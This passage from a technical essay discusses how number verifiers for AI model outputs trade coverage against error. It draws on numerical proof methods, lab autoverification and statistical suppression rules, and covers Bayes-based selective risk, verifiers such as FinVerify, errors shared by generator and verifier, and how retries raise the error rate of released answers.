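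The message should not hint at the withheld value. "Growth of about 8% could not be confirmed" releases the number with a caveat that the reader may drop. A message can also reveal the value indirectly. If the accounts show revenue of \$4.12 billion and the message says that the assistant's figure was 4.9% higher, the reader can calculate that it was about \$4.32 billion. Even "growth was strong, but I can't confirm the exact rate" makes a claim about the number that has not passed a check. Such hints also make the system's measurements inaccurate, because users act on a value that the system counts as withheld.

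If the check has found the right figure, the assistant can propose that figure instead. The replacement must pass the same checks as any other number, including a check that it answers the question. The system should log the rejected value so that its maintainers can find out whether the assistant or the verifier made the mistake.

### Numerical software that returns a proof or nothing

Other fields have dealt with withheld numbers for much longer. In numerical computing, an ordinary equation solver returns an approximate answer, usually with no guarantee of how close it is. A verification method returns an interval that provably contains the exact answer, or reports that it could not find such an interval. Rump (2010) reviews these methods and their limits, and his toolbox INTLAB implements many of them.

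To solve an equation $f(x) = 0$, the program first finds an approximate solution $\tilde{x}$ in the ordinary way. It then guesses an interval $Y$ for the error and computes a new interval:

$$X = -R f(\tilde{x}) + \left(1 - R f'(\tilde{x} + Y)\right) Y$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of $f$, and $R$ is roughly one divided by the slope at $\tilde{x}$. Every step uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up so that rounding errors cannot push the true value outside them. If $X$ lies strictly inside $Y$, a theorem guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution in $\tilde{x} + Y$, and that this solution lies in $\tilde{x} + X$.

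For example, given $x^2 - 2 = 0$, the approximation 1.414, $R = 0.35$ and an error interval from −0.001 to 0.001, the formula gives a new interval from about 0.00020 to 0.00022. This is well inside the original interval, which proves that the square root of 2 is between 1.41420 and 1.41423.

The test can also fail when a solution exists. The equation $x^2 - 2x + 1 = 0$ has one solution, $x = 1$. With the approximation 1.001, $R = 500$ and an error interval from −0.002 to 0.002, the formula gives −0.0045 to 0.0035, which is wider than the starting interval. No other starting interval would work, because the slope at the solution is zero. Adding even a tiny positive amount to the left-hand side would leave the equation with no real solution, so a method that allows for rounding errors cannot prove that one exists.

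A program on the website of Rump's Institute for Reliable Computing sets the result to NaN ("not a number") if the test has not succeeded after a fixed number of attempts, with the comment "inclusion failed". NaN here means "cannot tell", not "no solution", and sometimes it reflects only the limits of one method. In one comparison on a system of 16,000 equations, the toolbox returned NaN, while another verification package enclosed one of the unknowns to about nine digits.

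Another advantage of NaN is that any sum or product that includes one is also NaN, so withholding a value automatically withholds the results calculated from it. Comparisons need more care, because "NaN > 0.01" and "NaN ≤ 0.01" are both false. A check that rejects errors greater than 1% therefore lets a NaN through, while a check that accepts only errors of at most 1% stops it. Jeon repaired the gate's second rule in the same way, by requiring that the results be known to be good.

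Users cannot make these programs treat a failed proof as a success. Those who need a number anyway can call an ordinary solver, knowing that its answer comes without a proof. That answer may be badly wrong. One of INTLAB's demonstrations has 2,878 equations that are so sensitive to small errors that, according to its notes, the ordinary solver can hardly be expected to get a single digit right, yet the solver still returns a value for every unknown.

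### Laboratories that hold patients' results

Clinical laboratories cannot prove that a result is right, so they check the instrument and the individual result separately. To check the instrument, staff regularly measure control samples whose values they know. Under a common rule, they stop work if a control measures more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If a working instrument's measurements follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of control measurements will exceed this limit by chance. A limit of two standard deviations would catch smaller faults, but with two controls per run, it would also stop about 9% of runs when the instrument is working properly.

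A failed control shows that the laboratory cannot rely on the instrument, though individual patients' results may still be correct, so staff hold all the results from it until they have found the cause and the controls pass again. Bhardwaj and colleagues would call this incapacity, and retesting the patients' samples on the same instrument would not help.

For individual results, many laboratories use autoverification, in which software releases routine results without human review and holds the rest for a person to check. The software typically checks whether the controls passed, whether the instrument reported a problem, whether the value is in a plausible range, and whether it has changed too much since the patient's last test.

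Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.1 millimoles per litre yesterday and is 6.8 today. A true level of 6.8 can stop the heart. But red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst while a nurse is drawing the blood, the measured value is too high. The software holds the result because of the sudden change. A technologist looks at the sample, sees signs of burst cells and asks for a new one. If the sample looks normal, the technologist releases the result and phones the ward. The review needs a short deadline, because the high value may be real and holding it indefinitely could do as much harm as reporting a wrong result.

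Here, a trained technologist can override the software, using evidence it lacks, such as the sample itself. Releasing the result after review is part of the normal procedure, and the technologist can add a comment for the doctor.

American federal regulations require control results to be acceptable before a laboratory reports patients' results. After a failed control, the laboratory must also recheck patients' results since the last acceptable run, because the fault may have started before the control revealed it. Designers of number verifiers could copy both ideas. Every hour, they could test the verifier on a few figures with known answers, some right and some deliberately wrong, to see whether it still passes the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. If it doesn't, they would need to recheck the figures released since the last successful test.

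### Agencies that suppress unreliable statistics

Statistical agencies withhold numbers that they have calculated correctly but from too little data. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the American agency for health statistics. The agency wanted rules that a program could apply to large reports in which nobody can assess each estimate:

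1. Suppress the proportion if the sample has fewer than 30 people, or if its effective size is below 30.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval. Suppress the proportion if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
3. If the interval is at most 5 points wide, the proportion can be published.
4. If the width is between 5 and 30 points, divide it by the proportion itself. Suppress the proportion if the result is more than 130%.
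5. Send the estimate to an official for review if it would otherwise be published but is based on no events at all, or if the survey design gives too little information to judge the estimate's precision (fewer than 8 "degrees of freedom").

The effective size is the number of independently chosen people who would give an equally precise estimate, and it can be far below the actual number. In one example, a sample of 411 medical visits for colon and rectal cancers had an effective size of only 22 for estimating the share made to primary care offices, so the agency would suppress that estimate.

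Parker and colleagues apply the rules to the percentage of children aged 8 to 17 with elevated blood pressure:

| Group | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in points | Width relative to estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.6% | 1.6 | 320% | Publish |
| Non-Hispanic black | 2.0% | 0.3% to 6.4% | 6.1 | 305% | Suppress |
| Non-Hispanic Asian | 0.9% | 0.0% to 5.1% | 5.1 | 567% | Suppress |
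| Hispanic | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.1% | 2.7 | 108% | Publish |

The agency publishes the first estimate because its interval is narrow in absolute terms, even though its relative width is larger than the second's. Relative measures become very large for small percentages, so an older rule based only on a relative measure would have suppressed the 0.5% estimate as well.

The same measure gives different results for a percentage and its complement. The interval for black children without elevated blood pressure is also 6.1 points wide, but that is only 6.2% of 98.0%, so the agency can publish the 98.0%. Readers can then subtract it from 100% to get the suppressed 2.0%. The standards allow this but require a footnote warning that the complement may be unreliable. Suppressing both would lose useful information, and these rules are only about reliability. The agency has separate rules for confidential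 data.

Overrides follow a written procedure. In the survey's figures on people aged 60 and over, 47.8% of Asian men were overweight. This estimate met the limits on sample size and interval width but had only 7 degrees of freedom, so an official would decide whether to publish it. For large reports, the agency may suppress all such estimates automatically. In shorter reports, analysts can ask to publish even an estimate that fails the rules if readers can interpret it properly in context. The analysts must justify the request to the official, and they decide together. If the estimate is published, it carries a note that it does not meet the standards.

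According to CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates*, an asterisk in the published tables replaces a suppressed estimate, and a double asterisk marks an estimate whose complement is unreliable. The notes to each dataset or chart give the criteria.

Other publishers of health data use less strict rules. The DRC, which publishes results from a national survey of children's health, also suppresses estimates from fewer than 30 people, but it counts actual respondents instead of the effective sample size. It publishes estimates with wide intervals but marks them "interpret with caution". Under its rules, readers would see the share of cancer visits to primary care offices, with a warning. The limits also depend on the kind of number. The National Center for Health Statistics (2023) has separate standards for rates and counts, based on sample size and the relative width of the interval.

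All these limits cover only how much an estimate might vary from one sample to another. Parker and colleagues note that their standards do not address measurement errors or people who decline to take part. If a blood pressure monitor reads too high, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong percentage, so the estimate passes more easily.

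## How far can a number that passed the check be trusted?

A verifier passes some wrong numbers and stops some right ones. The chance that a passed number is right depends on how often the verifier makes each error and how often the assistant's numbers are right before the check.

### From error rates to trust

Suppose a share $p$ of the assistant's numbers are right. The verifier passes a share $\beta$ of the right numbers and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, so $\alpha$ is the false-accept rate. If the verifier always reaches a decision, the false-reject rate is $1-\beta$. If it sometimes returns "cannot tell", $1-\beta$ also includes the right numbers that got that result.

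Of all the numbers, a share $p\beta$ are right and pass, and a share $(1-p)\alpha$ are wrong and pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed number is right is

$$r = \frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)\alpha}$$

and the selective risk is $1-r$. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, also writes the result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a number is right by $\beta/\alpha$. The verifier in the earlier outage example passed 95% of right numbers and 10% of wrong ones, so its multiplier is 9.5. The table applies this multiplier to 1,000 numbers from each of three assistants.

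| Assistant's accuracy | Right numbers passed | Wrong numbers passed | Selective risk | Right numbers among those withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% | 25 of 475 (5%) |
| 92% | 874 | 8 | 0.9% | 46 of 118 (39%) |
| 98% | 931 | 2 | 0.2% | 49 of 67 (73%) |

With the same verifier, about one in ten of the numbers that pass is wrong for the first assistant, and about one in 500 for the third. A low selective risk may therefore reflect the assistant's accuracy more than the quality of the check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates the two by subtracting the assistant's accuracy from the accuracy of the passed answers, and calls the difference "verifier gain". The gain is 40.5 percentage points for the first assistant and 1.8 for the third.

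With the 92% assistant, halving the verifier's false-accept rate to 5% halves the selective risk. Passing every right number instead of 95% of them hardly changes the risk but releases 46 more right numbers. If the verifier passes wrong numbers as often as right ones ($\alpha = \beta$), passed answers are no more reliable than unchecked ones. If $\alpha$ is larger, they are less reliable, as happened when Sedoc and colleagues used a small model to check answers to very hard questions.

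The formula is exact when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the verifier's rates on this assistant's own numbers. A designer who takes them from a test on other numbers assumes the rates are the same for both, and often they aren't.

### FinVerify's five protocols

FinVerify, Guan and colleagues' verifier for financial answers, runs up to five checks, which they call protocols. They based these on 190 wrong answers from financial agents, which a language model sorted by the earliest cause of each mistake.

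| Protocol | What it requires | Share of the 190 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | The cited documents were public by the date the question sets | 1.6% |
| Source fidelity | The numbers appear in the evidence and agree with filed figures where these exist | 76.3% |
| Comparability | Numbers used together match in period, unit, entity and accounting basis, and the answer has the requested unit | 4.2% |
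| Accounting integrity | The calculation is correct and agrees with the company's own totals | 1.1% |
| Financial-model fidelity | The formula is the standard one, or the one the question gives | 16.8% |

Only two of the 190 errors were in the arithmetic or the sign, so a checker that only repeated each calculation would have missed nearly all of them. More often, the calculation was correct but used the wrong figures. One agent measured the importance of a Caterpillar division by dividing its revenue by the whole company's, which gave 19.1%. It had retrieved both denominators, but should have used the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

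The standard procedure has four steps:

1. A language model identifies the quantity that the question asks for. For each number in the calculation, it copies a quotation from the evidence and notes the number's period, unit, entity and accounting basis.
2. A program discards any quotation that is not in the evidence or does not contain the number.
3. Fixed rules decide which protocols apply. Source fidelity applies to every numerical answer, but temporal integrity applies only if there is a cut-off date.
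4. The gate accepts the answer only if every applicable protocol passes. As described earlier, it rejects only proven violations and otherwise abstains.

The second step stops the model from inventing a quotation, but the model can still attach the wrong year to a genuine one. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often it does.

### How much FinVerify releases

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with two simpler gates. One releases every answer, and the other uses a language model as a judge, which receives the question, the evidence and the answer and replies "accept" or "reject". All three were given the same answers. The hardest set was Agent Finance Reasoning, which has 357 answers from agents built on five models. Of those answers, 190 were wrong. For this set, the judge also received a record of the agent's work.

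| Gate | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 167 | 190 | 100% | 53.2% |
| Language-model judge | 155 | 120 | 77.0% | 43.6% |
| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 25.2% | 23.3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts, because the 81.2% it reports is the decision rate. FinVerify withheld 98 of the 167 right answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. It also rejected 135 wrong answers and abstained on another 34.

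FinVerify passed 41% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, so in the formula a pass multiplied the odds of being right by 3.7. The judge passed 93% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, so its pass multiplied the odds by only 1.5. Because the agents were wrong more often than right, 21 of the 90 answers FinVerify released were still wrong, nearly a quarter. The binomial upper bound on the error rate among released answers is about 32% at 95% confidence.

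The two gates' selective risks are hard to compare because the gates release such different shares of the answers. If FinVerify also released the answers on which it abstained, its coverage would rise to 44.0% and its selective risk to 35.0%. That risk is still lower than the 43.6% expected from a random selection of the judge's accepted answers, whatever its size. Matching the judge's coverage of 77.0% would also require releasing 118 of the answers FinVerify rejected. Choosing these at random would raise the risk to about 49%, so the judge is better for someone who wants that many answers.

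### Why filed facts make the difference

Guan and colleagues used four other sets of questions, all answered by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question in FinQA and TAT-QA comes with a short passage and a table. FinanceBench-67 has 67 questions about company filings. In XBRLFiling, the model has to calculate totals that have been removed from financial statements.

The rates in this table are again arithmetic on the paper's counts, leaving out answers that contained no number.

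| Questions | Risk with no check | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 16.1% | 97% | 1% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 32.8% | 64% | 18% | 49.3% | 12.1% |
| FinQA | 16.1% | 82% | 53% | 74.3% | 11.0% |
| TAT-QA | 9.1% | 93% | 80% | 90.7% | 7.9% |

Coverage is the exception, since it counts every question. FinVerify's selective risk on TAT-QA is a third of what it was on the agents' answers. The risk is low because the model was right 91% of the time without any check. The check itself did very little on TAT-QA, where it passed four fifths of the wrong answers.

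On XBRLFiling, only one of the 485 accepted answers was wrong, because FinVerify could check each answer against an independent source. Along with the XBRL tags on their figures, American companies file a "calculation linkbase", a list of which items add up to which total. FinVerify can look up the items, add them and compare the result with the answer.

One question was about Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025. The model answered \$8,946 million, the sum of four figures in the filing (3,225, 1,656, 1,963 and 2,102). The addition is correct, and the figures passed the checks on source, date and comparability. But the model left out inventory, the fifth item on the company's own list, and nothing in its calculation shows the omission. Including the \$4,804 million of inventory brings the total to \$13,750 million.

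In FinQA and TAT-QA, the verifier has only a passage and a table. It can confirm that the numbers appear there and that the arithmetic is right, but it has no separate source that specifies what the calculation should include. FinanceBench-67 is an intermediate case. FinVerify could read the full filings, but many of the questions depend on a definition or an interpretation that no filed fact settles. It accepted four wrong answers, though these may partly reflect how the test was marked. The reference answers are sentences, and all four values either appear in them or follow from them. For example, one answer was −3.0 where the reference described a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%.

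FinVerify and the judge each accepted 33 answers on FinanceBench-67, making this the only comparison at equal coverage. Four of the answers FinVerify accepted were wrong, compared with ten of those the judge accepted.

Results on XBRLFiling somewhat overstate how well this method works. The questions come from the same filed relationships that FinVerify draws on, and 591 of the 600 had a relationship it could use. An analyst's questions would match the filings less closely.

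### How many wrong answers tested the verifier?

The verifier in *VeriFin*, on which FinVerify builds, accepted no wrong answers on XBRLFiling from any of six models. It takes each value from the filed facts and finds the formula without using the proposed answer. It accepted 560 answers from GPT-5.5, all of them right, so the selective risk with that model is very likely below 1%. But GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers, and rejecting all three is compatible with a false-accept rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The evidence that the verifier catches mistakes comes from weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which gave about 460 wrong answers.

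The false-reject rate also varied by model. Among the answers the verifier decided, it rejected 6% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 68% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A designer who measured the rate with one model and then switched to the other would badly misjudge how many right answers the gate withholds.

FinVerify's results have further limits, most of which Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They derived the five protocols from the same 190 wrong answers they later used for testing, and no person checked how the errors were sorted. The judge had less evidence than FinVerify because it could not see the tables in the annual reports behind the agents' answers, or the full filings for FinanceBench-67 and XBRLFiling. Part of FinVerify's advantage may therefore come from its sources rather than its method. Guan and colleagues did not compare FinVerify with VeriFin. They also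 did not test it with individual protocols removed, so nobody knows how much the protocols on timing, comparability and definitions add. They recommend FinVerify as an aid to human reviewers.

### Right numbers among the rejected

A rejection changes the odds too. It multiplies the odds that a number is right by

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is 1/18 for the verifier in the first table. Even so, 73% of the numbers it withheld from the best assistant were right, because that assistant made so few mistakes. As an assistant improves, a larger share of what the gate withholds is right.

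*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical reviews in which several agents fill in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials. A verifier reads the page an agent cites, works out its own answer and compares it with the proposed value. One version, called agreement-gated, dropped any value the verifier did not reproduce, and 53% of the values dropped for this reason were correct.

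The verifier had some skill, even though about half of the values it disputed were correct. About 90% of all values were correct before the check, so a disagreement lowered the odds that a value was correct from roughly 10 to 1 to about 1 to 1. The verifier often failed because it missed a value that was on the page, and it could not distinguish this from a value that was absent.

Whether dropping these values was a mistake depends on how bad a blank is compared with a wrong value. Ahuja and colleagues scored a wrongly missing value as an error. By that standard, the verifier's disagreements did slightly more harm than good, spoiling 0.34% of the table's cells and correcting 0.26%. But 47% of the dropped values were wrong, so under Chow's rule dropping them is better than keeping them if a blank is less than 0.47 times as bad as a wrong value. The final version of the system keeps unconfirmed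 values, marks them and sends them to a reviewer, along with the cells on which the agents disagree. Reviewing 15.6% of the cells would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2% if the reviewer corrected every mistake among them.

Checkers that follow fixed rules can also reject right answers because of how they are written. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the verifiers used in training language models, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. These were usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. On mathematics, such checkers accept very few wrong answers but typically reject 7% to 14% of the right ones. Small design choices can also lead a checker to accept wrong answers. One accepted whole numbers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

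### A flat curve that hides a benefit

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for false references in scientific papers, using a mix of real references and invented or altered ones. Rejecting a reference means accusing the paper's author, so they concentrate on how often a program flags a real one. A program based on GPT-5.1 catches 84% of the false references but also flags 41% of the real ones. If 2% of references are false, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong, because there are 49 real references for every false one.

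Some of these mistakes come from treating a failed search as proof that a reference is false. Kim and colleagues looked up every reference in three databases. When they flagged references that had no match in at least one database, they caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 73% of the real ones, because each database is incomplete. When they flagged only references that had no match in any of the three, they flagged 5% of the real references but caught only 25% of the false ones. Many of the false references they missed were altered versions of real papers, whose titles are in the databases.

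Kim and colleagues' own checker, bibtex-updater, combines the stricter rule with a search for contradictions, such as the wrong authors. It abstains on about 14% of references, and they describe its risk-coverage curve as flat. It wrongly flagged 5.1% of all real references, and 5.6% of those on which it reached a decision. They conclude that cautious matching keeps the rate of false flags low and that abstention does not contribute.

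The "risk" on that flat curve is the share of real references that the checker flags. Selective risk for a gate would be the share of false references among those it passes, which the curve does not show. The published rates imply that abstention reduces this share from about 18% to about 1%. If undecided references count as passed, the checker passes about 596, of which about 109 are false. If the gate withholds them, it passes about 442, of which about four are false.

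More than half of the references in this test were false, so both percentages would be far lower in ordinary papers. The checker's developers also designed the benchmark, and they treat its results as an upper bound on the checker's performance elsewhere.

### A gate that rejected nothing by mistake

Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, describes an agent called QueryProof that answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries. Before a query runs, a program checks that it only reads data, that the tables and columns it uses exist, and that it joins the tables in a permitted way. After the query runs, another check confirms that it applied the right period and the filters that the metric's definition requires, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible.

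These checks rejected none of the 140 reference solutions that Lee knew to be correct, which puts the false-reject rate below about 2%, though they might reject the agent's own correct queries more often. Yet 14 of the 86 answers that passed in development were wrong (16%), as were 8 of the 24 that passed in a second set (33%). These percentages are selective risks, not false-accept rates, which would also require the number of wrong answers that the checks stopped.

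In the final test of 80 tasks, the agent returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were correct. The other 13 were for questions that were ambiguous or that the data could not settle, so the agent should have withheld 35% of the answers it returned. A number can be the correct result of its query and still mislead the person who asked, and no check on the query alone can prevent this.

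Lee also tried to rank the answers that had passed, so that the system could withhold the doubtful ones. A score based on the checks gave most of them the same value, because any answer with an unresolved problem had already failed. A model that predicted mistakes from the complexity of the query did worse. Its area under the risk-coverage curve was 43.6%, while a random ranking would have given about 35%. Lee had trained it only on questions that had answers, so it had not learned to flag answers to questions that had none.

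All of this evidence comes from invented companies. Lee designed the data, rules and labels, and discovered before the final test that phrases from the test questions had leaked into the agent's vocabulary. Removing those phrases does not undo any influence they had on the design.

### Errors that generator and verifier share

QueryProof's two checks use the same list of metric definitions that the agent uses to write its queries. If the list defines revenue without subtracting refunds, the agent calculates the wrong revenue, and both checks confirm that it followed the definition. A third check that reads the same list would not catch the error.

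The effect on selective risk can be large. Suppose the assistant still gets 80 of 1,000 figures wrong, but half of the wrong figures now come from a definition that the verifier from the first table also uses. The verifier then passes all 40 of those, along with 4 of the other 40.

| | Wrong figures released | Selective risk | Selective risk after a second, similar verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 8 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
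| Half the errors shared | 44 | 4.8% | 4.6% |

With Aksu's formula, a designer can multiply the ratios of several verifiers only if their mistakes are independent given whether the answer is right. The second verifier here uses the same definition as the first, so it catches almost none of the errors the first one misses.

Sharing data has the same effect. When FinVerify applies a standard formula, it uses the agent's inputs and relies on a separate protocol to check their source. If the agent took revenue from the wrong row and the protocol doesn't catch the error, the formula reproduces the agent's answer. When FinVerify applies the company's filed formulas, it uses the filed values instead, which is how it found the missing inventory.

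When the same model produces and checks an answer, shared errors are harder to fix, because there is no list or table to replace. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged the other models' mistakes without knowing whose they were. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each one's mistakes were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. At an odds ratio of 4, a model that accepts half of the others' mistakes would accept 80% of its own.

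Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem. When a model that had been wrong worked on the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same mistake or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. This may affect EviSearch, whose verifier also answers before it compares but runs on the same model as the agents. It reproduced 98.9% of the values in a table that was only 91.7% accurate, so it probably reproduced most of the wrong values too. (The comparison is rough, because the accuracy score gives partial credit and includes empty cells.)

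Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They asked the model for a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then had it look for that detail without seeing either answer. With this check, the system withdrew 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. For a company's revenue, the equivalent question might be whether the row covers the whole company or one division. They tested small models on questions about images, so the rates may be quite different for a modern assistant reading accounts.

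Better assistants may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as generators with 15 as verifiers, found that verifiers reject weak generators' errors more easily because their mistakes are more obvious, such as self-contradictions. Obvious mistakes become rarer as the generator improves. If an assistant's accuracy rises from 92% to 98% but the verifier's false-accept rate rises from 10% to 40%, the verifier still lets through about 8 wrong figures per 1,000 it checks.

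*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that designers should measure a verifier on the generator's own mistakes. Deliberately falsified figures, like those suggested earlier for hourly tests, show whether the verifier is still working, but they don't reveal errors it shares with the assistant, because a random change to a number rarely resembles the assistant's own mistakes. In the example above, such a test would give a false-accept rate of 10%, when the true rate is 55%. To find this difference, someone has to check a random sample of passed figures against a source that neither the assistant nor the verifier used, and repeat the check whenever either of them changes.

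## What do retries and withheld values do to the numbers that are released?

So far, the assistant has proposed one answer to each question, and the gate has released or withheld it. Many systems try again after a rejection, so the assistant gets several chances to produce an answer that passes. Retrying raises coverage but can make the released answers less reliable.

### Retrying until an answer passes

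Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and never right on the other half, perhaps because it lacks the documents it needs. The verifier passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Attempts are independent, and the system releases the first answer that passes. For 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| Attempts allowed | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk |
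|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 55 | 50.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 491 | 100 | 59.1% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 495 | 210 | 70.5% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 495 | 331 | 82.6% | 40.1% |
| Unlimited | 495 | 505 | 100% | 50.5% |

Retries go mostly to questions that the generator cannot answer. After the first attempt, 495 questions are left, and 450 of them are unanswerable. The second attempt releases about 86 more answers, 45 of them wrong. The third releases 44, about 41 of them wrong. With unlimited attempts, every unanswerable question eventually gets a wrong answer that passes.

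The verifier does not get worse with repeated attempts, but the share of right answers among those it checks falls from 45% on the first attempt to 8% on the second. By the earlier Bayes calculation, an answer that passes on the second attempt is therefore much less likely to be right. If the generator instead had a 45% chance of being right on every attempt at every question, five attempts would raise coverage to 97% and leave selective risk at 10.9%.

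### Evidence on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in programs written by language models (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with the few tests that come with each task as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. Programs that passed on later attempts were more likely to be wrong. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones dropped out within a few attempts.

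Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted points for a wrong one and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the researchers treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The effect was strong for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

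In their figures, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 58% of the tasks about 87% of the time and the rest about 13% of the time, and the tests passed a quarter of its wrong programs. If attempts are independent, these figures imply that selective risk rises from 16.5% with one attempt to 28.4% with unlimited attempts. All of this evidence comes from programming tasks with tests written by people.

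Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, on any single question, the probability that the first answer to pass is correct equals the verifier's precision on that question. This holds however many answers were rejected first, because each attempt is independent. When retries raise selective risk, they therefore do so by changing the mix of questions that get answered.

They also show that retries can improve accuracy if the designer uses them to make up for the coverage lost with a stricter verifier. Suppose the verifier in the example had a stricter setting that passed half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. With five attempts, coverage would be 50.0% and selective risk 5.1%. The original setting with one attempt has almost the same coverage and twice the risk. On a single question, accuracy keeps rising as the verifier becomes stricter, as long as each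 step removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. But Dorner and colleagues prove that results at lenient settings generally cannot predict how far accuracy will rise, so the designer has to test the strict setting.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for retries. If the generator is right with probability $p$ on a question, and the verifier passes a share $\beta$ of right answers and $\alpha$ of wrong ones, the chance of releasing a right answer within $N$ attempts is

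$$\frac{p\beta}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = p\beta + (1-p)\alpha$$

Here $s$ is the chance that any one attempt passes. The result never falls as $N$ grows, so retries look harmless on any test that counts a withheld answer as a failure. In the first example, the score on such a test would rise from 45% to 49.5%, while the number of wrong answers released would rise from 55 to 505.

Iyengar's data suggest that the split between possible and impossible questions is plausible. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 mathematics problems but almost never solved 44 of them. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) and other research on repeated sampling call this figure "coverage". Coverage includes questions where the right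 answer is among the attempts but the system fails to pick it out.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports more encouraging results from 144 pairs of generator and verifier. Across these pairs, the gain in accuracy from a single round of checking predicted how much a system improved when it could retry up to ten times. However, the system kept its last answer if none passed, so it never withheld anything. A correlation across pairs is also little help in estimating the size of the improvement on a particular set of questions. In the first example, answers that pass a single round of checking are 44 percentage points more accurate than unchecked ones, but unlimited retries improve accuracy over all questions by only 4.5 points.

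Stroebl and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible because the first concerns selective risk, the share of passed programs that are wrong, and the second concerns the false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and all right programs passed, about 12% of Vicuna's passed programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

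### Limiting and measuring retries

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. In the first example, the second attempt adds more wrong answers than right ones, so a designer who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good should allow only one attempt.

The cap on attempts must cover the whole run, because a failure at a late step may send the work back to an earlier step and restore that step's attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit the total number of these repairs. If each of three steps may make five attempts and the run allows two repairs, the run can make at most (2 + 1) × 3 × 5 = 45 attempts. A separate repair limit for each step would not be enough, because two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

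The system should also show how many attempts an answer took. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a certificate looks the same whether the system allows one attempt or ten. With a false-accept rate of 10%, an impossible question gets a wrong answer 10% of the time if the system allows one attempt and 65% of the time if it allows ten. In the first example, an answer that passes on the first attempt has an 11% chance of being wrong, and one that passes on the third has a 92% chance. "Passed on attempt 3" may mean little to a reader, so the designer could show the measured error rate for that attempt or withhold such answers.

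To guarantee an error rate, the designer has to calibrate the whole loop by running it on labelled questions, with the same cap on attempts and the same feedback as in use, and counting the mistakes among the answers it releases. Someone who tested only the first attempt would expect a risk of 10.9% from the five-attempt system, whose true risk is 29.8%. The designer can choose the cap by using Learn then Test to test a cap of one attempt, then two, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With 1,000 labelled questions and a risk limit of 15%, this procedure would usually certify a cap of one attempt and stop at two.

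Related methods have somewhat different aims. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) jointly calibrates the rules for stopping sampling and for rejecting poor samples. The guarantee is that the final set contains at least one acceptable answer, so a set of nine wrong growth rates and one right one would satisfy it. Iyengar uses a small labelled sample to choose the number of attempts and the verifier's threshold, and comes within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice on new tasks. His method maximises the share of all questions answered correctly, so a designer using it for a gate would have to add a limit on selective risk.

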